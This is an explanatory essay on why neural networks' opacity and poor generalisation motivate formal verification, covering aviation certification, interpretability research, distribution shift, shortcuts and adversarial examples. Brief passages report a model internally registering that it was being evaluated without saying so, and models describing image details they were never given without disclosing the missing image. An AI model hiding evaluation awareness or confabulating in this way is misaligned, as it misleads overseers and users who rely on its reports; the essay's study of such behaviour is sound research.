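# Opacity and failure to generalise in neural networks as reasons for formal verification

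## How does a trained network differ from a written program?

Formal verification of a trained neural network means proving mathematically that it behaves as required on every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers. An automatic procedure, rather than a person, sets these numbers by working through examples. These networks recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages and write text. Engineers would also like to use them in equipment whose failure can kill people, such as aircraft.

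Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces both neural networks and program verification to Alan Turing. In 1948 Turing proposed "unorganized machines", a very simple form of neural network that could learn. A year later he proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops and always gives the right answer. He did this by establishing a fact about each instruction and then combining the facts. Proofs about programs still follow that pattern, as do proofs about networks, but a person can learn much less from reading a trained network's instructions than from reading those of a written program.

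### A written program and its paper trail

For example, a program might limit how fast an autopilot can turn an aircraft. Its input r is the requested turn rate in degrees per second, positive to the right and negative to the left. The aircraft must never turn faster than 3 degrees per second in either direction.

```
read r
if r > 3 then r = 3
output r
```

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must do, consisting of one or more *properties*. Each property pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition that the outputs must then meet. The limiter needs a limit property (for every r, the output lies between −3 and 3) and a pass-through property (if r already lies between −3 and 3, the output equals r). Without the pass-through property, a program that always outputs 0 would meet the specification.

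*Formal verification* means mathematically proving or disproving that a system meets its specification for every input covered. The pass-through property is easy to prove: if r is at most 3, the second line does nothing and the third line outputs r. The limit property is false because a request of −5 produces an output of −5. That request is a *counterexample*, a specific input that violates the property. If the programmer changes the second line to r = max(−3, min(3, r)), both properties hold, and a proof of a few lines covers infinitely many values of r.

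Ordinary testing could have missed the fault. A tester who tried the inputs 1, 2 and 10 would have seen the correct outputs, 1, 2 and 3.

Even for aircraft software, though, proof is the exception. Engineers mostly rely on careful documentation, for which aviation has unusually detailed rules. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes how this works under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines and the results of the tests. They must also be able to trace the code back to the requirements, so that they can spot any line that serves none.

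Reviewers then compare the requirements, the design and the code, and testers measure coverage. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, explain that requirements coverage checks whether the tests exercise every requirement, while structural coverage looks for code that those tests never reach. Inputs of 1 and 10 exercise every line of the faulty limiter and both outcomes of its "if", so its structural coverage is complete. Checking requirements coverage reveals that no test covers turns to the left. A careful reader would probably have noticed the fault sooner, because the program contains nothing about negative numbers.

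DO-178C requires more of this work when a software failure could do more harm. It sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

All of these activities count as *verification* in the engineer's broad sense, which includes reviews and tests as well as proofs. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, a NASA guide by Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), distinguishes verification, "Build the Product Right", from *validation*, "Build the Right Product". If 3 degrees per second is too fast for the aircraft, the corrected limiter still passes verification but fails validation, and a proof that it enforces the limit would not reveal the problem.

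### The same function as a network

The limiter can also be a neural network, which is built from *neurons*, or nodes. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the results and one more number, the *bias*, and passes the sum through a simple function. In many networks that function is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Albarghouthi starts with nearly the smallest possible example, max(0, 2x + 1), which has a weight of 2 and a bias of 1. An input of 3 gives 7. An input of −2 gives −3 before the ReLU and 0 after it.

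Neurons sit in *layers*, each feeding the next. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the rule for a layer as

V_i = ReLU(W_i V_(i-1) + B_i)

Here V_(i-1) is the list of values from the previous layer, W_i is the table of weights between the two layers, B_i is the list of biases, and V_i is the resulting list of values. The ReLU acts on each entry separately. The first layer is the input, and the layers between the first and the last are called "hidden" layers. The last layer often omits the ReLU so that the network can output negative numbers.

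Two hidden neurons are enough for the turn limiter. Give each of them a weight of 1, and give them biases of 3 and −3, so that they compute ReLU(r + 3) and ReLU(r − 3). Give the output neuron weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of −3. The whole network is then

output = ReLU(r + 3) − ReLU(r − 3) − 3

For r = 10, the hidden values are 13 and 7, and the output is 13 − 7 − 3 = 3. For r = 2, they are 5 and 0, and the output is 2. For r = −5, both are 0, and the output is −3. The network gives the same output as the corrected program for every possible r.

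The second line of the corrected program enforces the requirement "never faster than 3", but no single weight in the network does. The network stays within the limit because, once r passes 3, the second hidden neuron subtracts exactly as much as the first one adds. A reader can still recover this rule from two hidden neurons with some school algebra, but the networks that Katz and colleagues studied, prototypes of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, have 300 ReLU neurons each. Even those are tiny for a field where models often contain millions of weights or far more.

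### Where the numbers come from

The weights in the example above were set by hand, but a real network gets its weights through *training*. Most commonly, developers collect examples, each pairing an input with the output they want. Training starts from arbitrary weights. An algorithm then runs the network on the examples, measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

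Suppose a network has a single weight w and computes w times x, and an input of 2 should give 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w slightly reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves w to 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.6. The output becomes 5.2, and the squared error falls to 0.64. A step size of 0.5 would have moved w to 9 and raised the error to 144. Mackall and colleagues compare gradient descent to a good skier who picks the steepest way down a hill. They warn that small steps make progress slow, while large ones bounce back and forth across the valley.

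A network can do well on its training examples by fitting their peculiarities, so developers hold some data back. Durand and colleagues describe the usual division into three sets. Developers use the *training set* to adjust the weights and the *validation set* to choose settings such as the number of layers ("validation" does not have its engineering meaning here). They use the *test set* to measure the finished network. For aircraft, Durand and colleagues propose that a separate team guard the test set so that the developers never see it.

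The test result estimates *generalisation*, which means correct behaviour on inputs that were not among the training examples. All the sets come from the same mix of situations, so the estimate is reliable only for inputs from that mix, and conditions in use may differ.

In the turn limiter, a small error in one weight can pass testing and still cause a large fault. Suppose that developers train the two-neuron network on requests between −10 and 10, and that training ends with a weight of −0.99 where the hand-made version has −1. The largest error in that range occurs at r = 10, where the output is 3.07, so the network passes a test that tolerates errors of 0.1. If a faulty sensor then sends a request of 1,000, the output is 1,003 − 0.99 × 997 − 3 = 12.97, more than four times the limit. The training procedure worked as designed. It reduced the error on the examples, but nothing in it specified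 the limit. Mackall and colleagues cautioned in 2002 that a low average error does not mean that training has adequately covered the full range of conditions.

### Where the chain breaks

An engineer who had to certify the trained limiter under DO-178C could still easily review the code that multiplies and adds, which is short and ordinary. But the same code, with different weights, could spot runways in camera images. Neural networks do execute instructions, so Mackall and colleagues were not quite right to write that they "do not execute a set of predefined instructions". However, those instructions determine almost none of a network's behaviour, which comes from weights that no engineer wrote.

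Dmitriev and colleagues regard it as practically impossible to map automatically tuned weights to the particular functions of a network, and therefore to meet the tracing objectives of DO-178C. They call this the traceability issue. Durand and colleagues point out that engineers derive the constants in conventional flight software, such as those of a yaw controller, from physics or from requirements. Learned weights have no such origin. Different inputs also activate different subsets of the weights, so an engineer cannot follow how any one weight affects the output. Methods for explaining networks exist, but Durand and colleagues judge that they do not meet the expectations for software certification.

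The other links fail along with tracing. Reviewers cannot check a table of weights for accuracy or consistency by reading it. Structural coverage is still easy to measure, but it no longer means much. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which a single randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage, because every input runs through the same multiplications. Calling the weights configuration data, a category DO-178C provides for, does not help either, because the standard would then require engineers to verify all the behaviour that results from the contents of the file. That is practical for a small settings table, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

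Because the weights come from the training data, engineers could instead run the chain through the data, by showing that the data reflect the requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has taken roughly this approach. Its 2024 guidance describes a shift "from programming to learning" and proposes "learning assurance", a body of planned evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the result generalises well enough. Good data make a good network more likely, but engineers still cannot tell from the data which function the training algorithm produced, as the weight of −0.99 illustrates.

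How much the break matters depends on the level of the software. At level D, one step above "no effect on safety", DO-178C does not apply its objectives for detailed, low-level requirements, and Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network can already satisfy all the remaining objectives. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, researchers have shown conventional processes to work up to level C for selected applications, such as reading runway signs, but not above it. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft industry standard for machine learning in aviation, also limits the first issue to level C, and EASA likewise said that it would initially reject learned components at levels A and B. Binding rules are not yet in place. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and had yet to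 respond to the public comments by September 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

Durand and colleagues propose an alternative to proof. They would estimate a network's probability of failure from well-chosen samples without inspecting its internals, much as engineers qualify hardware. They object that formal verifiers are slow and can handle only small networks. Christensen and colleagues answer that statistical testing alone cannot be sufficient, since no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. The two groups disagree about what engineers can know about a network without inspecting its internals, and about how far results on some inputs apply to the rest.

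The first question arises from *opacity*, which means that engineers can see every number in a network but have no account of its behaviour that they can read and check. The second arises from *failure to generalise*, in which a network behaves correctly on its training examples, and on test inputs like them, but goes wrong on others.

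## Why can engineers not read what a network has learned?

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three reasons an algorithm can be opaque, looking at systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. A bank may keep its credit-scoring formula secret. It may publish the formula as code that most applicants cannot read because they never learned to program. Or the formula may come from machine learning and work unlike the way people reason, so even an expert with full access cannot explain why an applicant got a low score.

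The kind of opacity that matters for verification is the mismatch between the model's computation and human reasoning. Disclosure can end secrecy and education can supply missing technical skill, but neither helps with this mismatch. Engineers who have to certify a network usually have all of its weights, and they can repeat any computation exactly because those weights no longer change. In a sense they already have a perfect description of the network, but it is as long as the network itself, and in general they can use it to find out how the network handles an input only by running the network on that input.

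Engineers cannot read what a network has learned because they lack a description that is shorter than the network itself and predicts its behaviour. The turn limiter outputs the requested turn rate, limited to 3 degrees per second in either direction. That description covers every possible request, and an engineer can compare it with the requirements in seconds. Nobody has written a comparable description, even a book-length one, of a network that finds runways in camera images.

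### How one neuron can serve several concepts

Engineers could more easily find a short account of what a network has learned if each neuron stood for one thing that people have a word for. They could label the neurons and then read the weights between them as rules, such as "wheels and a windscreen make a car". Early researchers found many neurons in image networks that matched recognisable concepts, but they also found *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to things that seem unrelated. A well-known example in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

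For years the leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Some researchers now dispute how much real networks do this, but a layer of four neurons shows how it could work. Four neurons form six pairs, so each of six concepts can have its own pair.

| The picture shows | Neurons that output 1 |
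|---|---|
| a car | 1 and 2 |
| a cat | 1 and 3 |
| a tree | 1 and 4 |
| a boat | 2 and 3 |
| a face | 2 and 4 |
| a whale | 3 and 4 |

The next layer has one neuron for each concept, which adds the outputs of that concept's pair and a bias of −1. The car neuron computes ReLU(n1 + n2 − 1), where n1 and n2 are the outputs of neurons 1 and 2. A picture of a car turns on both, so the car neuron outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A picture of a cat turns on neurons 1 and 3, so the car neuron outputs 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. As long as each picture shows only one of the six things, the network identifies it correctly. The number of concepts the network can represent this way grows much faster than the number of neurons, since 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs.

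The scheme fails when concepts appear together. A picture of a car next to a whale turns on all four neurons. Every neuron in the next layer then outputs 1, as if the picture also showed a cat, a tree, a boat and a face. Training does little to remove such an error if the combination is rare in the examples, because the error then hardly affects the average error that training reduces.

An engineer who studies neuron 1 alone finds that it responds to cars, cats and trees. The concept "car" is spread over two neurons, neither of which responds only to cars. In a real network, a concept may be spread over far more than two neurons, with unequal weights, and engineers have no list of which combinations represent which concepts.

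### What happens to reviews and tests

The four-neuron network also shows why the usual checks on aircraft software fail. Suppose a requirement forbids the network to output "cat" when the picture contains no cat. In a written program, an engineer could trace that requirement to the lines that deal with cats and review them. In the network, the cat neuron takes input from neurons 1 and 3, and both of those weights are correct. The fault appears only when a car and a whale share a picture, and no weight or neuron represents that combination. The engineer can't easily repair the fault either, because weakening neuron 1 would suppress the false cat but also make the network worse at recognising real cats, cars and trees.

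Test coverage is no better a guide. Running the network on any one picture executes every line of the code, so a tester might set a stricter target and require each of the four neurons to turn on at least once. A picture of a car and a picture of a whale would meet that target, and the network would classify both correctly. The tester still wouldn't know how the network would classify a picture containing both a car and a whale.

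### What explanation methods achieve

Many researchers have tried to explain what a network has learned by using tools that analyse it after training. Early tools for image networks produce *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered for an output. The simplest version calculates, for each pixel, how much the network's score for "bird" would change if that pixel changed slightly. The map looks convincing if the highlighted pixels lie on the bird.

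Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the maps after each step. Random weights contain nothing from the training examples, so a map that explains learned behaviour should change a great deal. They also trained networks on examples with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on test images, so their maps should also differ from those of a properly trained network.

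The simple gradient maps and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without any training. Some other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost as soon as the randomising began, but the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, so someone judging by eye could have accepted the map as an explanation of a network that no longer worked.

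These tests also have a weakness, because whether a method passes depends partly on the pictures and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes an experiment with pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the object that mattered for each network and gave visibly different maps for an untrained one. Researchers also have no "correct" saliency maps to compare the results with. Even a faithful map would only show an engineer where the evidence lay in one picture, not how the network used that evidence or what it would do with the next picture.

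*Circuit tracing*, a more ambitious method, aims to recover the steps of the computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Because they considered the model's own neurons too polysemantic to read, they trained a replacement model with 30 million "features", each of which is active only occasionally and often matches a concept. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of which features strengthened which others on the way to the output.

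In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, it output other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, it output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step about Texas, although the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

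The method covers much less than a certifier would need. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, so they fill the gaps with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy over the components that move information between words without explaining them. Each graph applies to a single prompt, so an engineer with a perfect graph for the Dallas prompt would still need another for Oakland.

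Circuit tracing needs a replacement model only if the original neurons are too tangled to study directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that they are not. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, helped introduce the idea of superposition but now thinks it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He attributes the model's messy late layers to flaws in its architecture. When he trained improved versions that were no larger on the same data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, whereas earlier researchers had found almost none that were. He contends that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

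Cammarata makes a similar case for language models. His preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output. A project he started in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and measures, and he warns that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job.

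Later work supports part of this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model each time it ran, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron that responds to prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper), so it looks polysemantic only if one ignores its effect. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

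So each neuron may represent fewer unrelated concepts than the four-neuron network suggests, but concepts are still spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap report that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Superposition may also occur in the "residual stream", the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its results. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it there but not in the neurons, where she thinks interference would cause too much noise.

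Other specialists doubt that this changes the overall picture much. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update. Size is part of the difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each step to keep the rise in error in each within 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so an account of even one predicted word gets longer as models grow.

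A more basic problem for certification is that understanding each part of a network is not enough to check the whole. A researcher could truthfully describe the turn limiter's second hidden neuron as "cancels whatever exceeds 3" whether its weight is the hand-made −1 or the trained −0.99. With −1 the network always respects the limit, but with −0.99 it does not always do so. Descriptions in words can show roughly how a network works and may lead an engineer to a fault, but they are too imprecise to rule faults out.

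The Anthropic team that developed circuit tracing no longer puts complete explanation first. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, December 3, 2026) wrote that the team had long aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proven difficult, and other needs had become more urgent. For example, newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning miss more. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

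One approach that Lindsey considers promising is translating a model's internal numbers into plain language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to do this with two copies of a language model. One copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but wrote nothing about it. However, training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even understandable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but Lindsey says they are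 not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

### Why not use a model that people can read?

If explanations are so unreliable, engineers could avoid opaque models altogether, as Rudin (2019) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Her main argument is that an explanation that agreed with the opaque model on every input would be an equivalent model and could replace it. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and its users do not know which. An explanation that is right nine times out of ten is not good enough for medicine or criminal justice.

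Rudin also denied that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. She and her colleagues used an algorithm to find a short list of rules for the same task. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A judge can read them in a few seconds and may well object to them, for instance because they treat young men differently from young women. The advantage of a readable model is that such objections concern the rule actually in use.

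The example is weaker evidence against neural networks than it may seem. COMPAS is opaque chiefly because its owner keeps it secret, so disclosure might have been enough to make it understandable. More importantly, a judge already understands age and number of prior offences. Rudin limited her claim about accuracy largely to data of this kind, where each input is a meaningful quantity.

The brightness of one pixel in a camera image doesn't show whether there is a runway ahead, and when the aircraft banks, the same runway falls on different pixels. A list of rules about individual pixels would therefore be too long to read or too inaccurate to use. Nobody has built a fully readable model that recognises objects in photographs nearly as well as a neural network does.

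Rudin's answer for images was a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a certain species because its head resembles one in a training picture, and a person can look at both. She and her colleagues reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. But the layers that measure resemblance are as unreadable as those in an ordinary network. An engineer can see which examples were matched but not why they count as similar, or whether the network would still match them in fog.

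Engineers can at least keep the unreadable part small. They can use a network to locate the runway and an ordinary program to decide what the aircraft should do, though a mistake by the network would still give the program the wrong location.

Rudin's objection has more force against the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied. Their inputs are a handful of physical quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, so the difficulty of perception does not justify using an opaque model. Developers used the networks to replace a lookup table of about two gigabytes, which took up too much memory. An engineer can look up any entry in the table and see the advice it gives, but no engineer could read all of it, so the table is not a short account of the system's behaviour either.

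## Why do good test results not carry over to new conditions?

Engineers who cannot understand how a network works can still test it on held-out examples and expect a similar error rate in use. Under the right conditions, that expectation is mathematically justified.

### What a test score guarantees

Suppose a network misclassifies 400 of 10,000 test images, an error of 4%. Its *true error* is the share it would get wrong in an endless supply of images from the same source. The test images are only a sample, like the people in an opinion poll, so the true error is probably not exactly 4%. Hoeffding's inequality, a result in statistics from 1963, limits how far off the sample can be. With n test items, the probability that the test error and the true error differ by t or more is at most

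2 × e^(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, set this expression to 0.05 and solve for t:

t = √(ln 40 / 2n) = √(3.69 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136

The true error lies within about 1.4 percentage points of 4%. The formula does not depend on any property of the network, so it works equally well for networks with ten weights or ten billion.

A test result reliably predicts a network's performance in use only if the test items are independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs it will receive in use, and developers have not used those items to adjust or choose the network. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) write in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that this same-distribution assumption underlies "essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning".

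The guarantee also applies only to the average error. A network with a true error of 4% could get every picture of a foggy runway wrong if such pictures make up no more than 4% of the mix.

### When the mix of inputs changes

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those in the training distribution. For example, a network might get 1% of daytime images and 30% of night-time images wrong. If 5% of the test images show night scenes, the test error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%. If the network is then used somewhere with long winters, where 60% of the images show night scenes, the error becomes 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 30% = 18.4%. The network is the same, and Hoeffding's inequality still holds for the old mix of day and night images.

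Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers under about the mildest change in conditions they could arrange. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare classifiers. For each, they repeated the original procedure, with the same sources of pictures and the same instructions for the people who checked the labels. Every model did worse on the new sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 new images, chance could explain about one point of that drop.

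Recht and colleagues tried to copy ImageNet's distribution by following the original method for building its test set, but they missed it by enough to lower accuracy by ten points. They concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. If years of tuning on the old test sets had caused the drop, the newest models, which had been through the most tuning, should have lost the most. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the more accurate ones lost less.

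Moving a product to another country changes the distribution much more. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes traffic-sign networks that two researchers trained on German signs. The largest classified 96.45% of German test signs correctly, but only 88.17% of Belgian signs and 81.50% of Chinese ones. Unfamiliar types of sign do not explain the drop, because the researchers had removed every type missing from the German collection, which left 23 Belgian types and 15 Chinese ones. A smaller network scored lower on the German signs (95.28%) but higher on the Chinese ones (83.90%), so an engineer who used German test scores to choose between the two for China would have picked the worse one.

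Some failures occur without any distribution shift. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* that a finite training set leaves out some rare cases even when it comes from the right distribution. A test set can leave them out for the same reason. If a situation appears once in 100,000 images, a test set of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not containing it. If the test set did contain one such image, misclassifying it would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points. Yet a camera system that classifies ten images a second would meet the situation about every three hours.

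A held-out test exposes crude *overfitting*, where a network merely fits the peculiarities of its training examples, as Adebayo and colleagues' networks did with shuffled labels. A test is much less use when the peculiarity is one that the test items share. Amir and colleagues discuss networks that learn arithmetic, such as adding up their inputs or simply outputting the number they receive. These often succeed on numbers from the range used in training and get much worse outside it, as the turn limiter with the weight of −0.99 did. (Their own remedy is to train several networks and keep those that a verifier shows to agree closely across the whole range of interest.)

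### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A *shortcut* is a pattern that gives right answers on the training and test data but has little to do with the task. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around the lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink was an excellent clue in the data. In a clinic that used the network to help decide which lesions were suspicious, nobody would have drawn the marks yet. The training algorithm had worked correctly, since using the ink did improve accuracy on the training data. It would also have improved accuracy in a test on photographs from the same source.

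Current large models take shortcuts too. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures from six benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to measure how well models understand images and video. Four models, among them Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The models often described details of a picture they had not been given, without mentioning that it was missing.

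The team then trained a small language model that cannot process images, using the text of a large public collection of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every frontier model they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The developers had followed good practice by keeping the test questions out of training, but the questions themselves contained clues to the answers.

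*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer picture of such clues through an audit of six sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. Across 13 configurations of open models, average accuracy was 62.63% with everything supplied, 53.96% without the image and 29.71% with only the answer options. One clue is that the right answer is often the longest and most specific. When the team evened out the options in 306 questions with this clue, accuracy fell by 6.58 points.

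Some of the accuracy without images is legitimate, since a patient's age and symptoms help narrow down a diagnosis, and Wang and colleagues note that models may still use the images. But a hospital cannot tell from a score of 62.63% how much of that accuracy would remain if its doctors phrased their questions differently.

### Networks that tie on the test

Sometimes several rules fit the training data equally well, whereas with a shortcut the data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently on other data.

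The turn limiter can fail this way if it has a third hidden neuron, ReLU(r − 10), with an output weight of 1. For every request up to 10, the new neuron outputs 0 and the network works perfectly. For a request of 1,000, the neuron adds 990 to the correct answer of 3, so the network commands the aircraft to turn at 993 degrees per second. If all the examples lie between −10 and 10, gradient descent will never fix this, because a neuron that outputs 0 on every example has no effect on the error, so its weights keep their arbitrary starting values. Training from other starting values might leave a harmless neuron instead, and the two networks would have identical test scores.

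D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in full-sized image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. They also ran the last stage of training 30 times for BiT, a larger network already trained on a far bigger collection of images. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on pictures that a program had corrupted in various ways, and on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

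| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies had nearly the same scores on ordinary pictures. On pixelated pictures, the spread in their scores was more than twenty times as large, and a copy's score on ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, two copies gave different answers for about half of the images.

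The same thing happened with a network for detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina. The accuracy of ten versions, again differing only in their random starting values, varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. If a clinic with that camera bought one of these versions, the accuracy it got would depend partly on those random values, and its engineers could not tell from the weights which version they had. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour that an application requires. That helps if someone has thought of the behaviour and has suitable test data.

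### Changes made on purpose

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a network could fail on inputs almost identical to ones it handled correctly. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error, this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make a network fail are called *adversarial examples*.

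"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a network that read handwritten digits with an error of 1.64% on test images and none on its training images. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, changes chosen to cause errors, typically 0.058 per pixel, made it misread all of the training images. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error of only 5%. In the same paper, changes too small to notice made AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, answer "ostrich" for a series of pictures that did not show one.

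Random noise is much weaker than a deliberate change of the same size because its effects mostly cancel out. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable to deliberate changes mainly because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. A digit image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose a neuron gives each pixel a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the sum will raise it by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. If the directions are random, the typical shift is only √784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.14, which is 28 times smaller, and this gap widens as the number of pixels grows.

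Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling hardly ever hits, which explains why ordinary test sets did not reveal them. A test score can accurately estimate the average error even when every test image has a nearly identical neighbour that the network misclassifies.

Researchers have found that some adversarial examples made for one network also fool others, including networks with different numbers of neurons or trained on entirely separate data. An attacker may therefore not need access to the network under attack.

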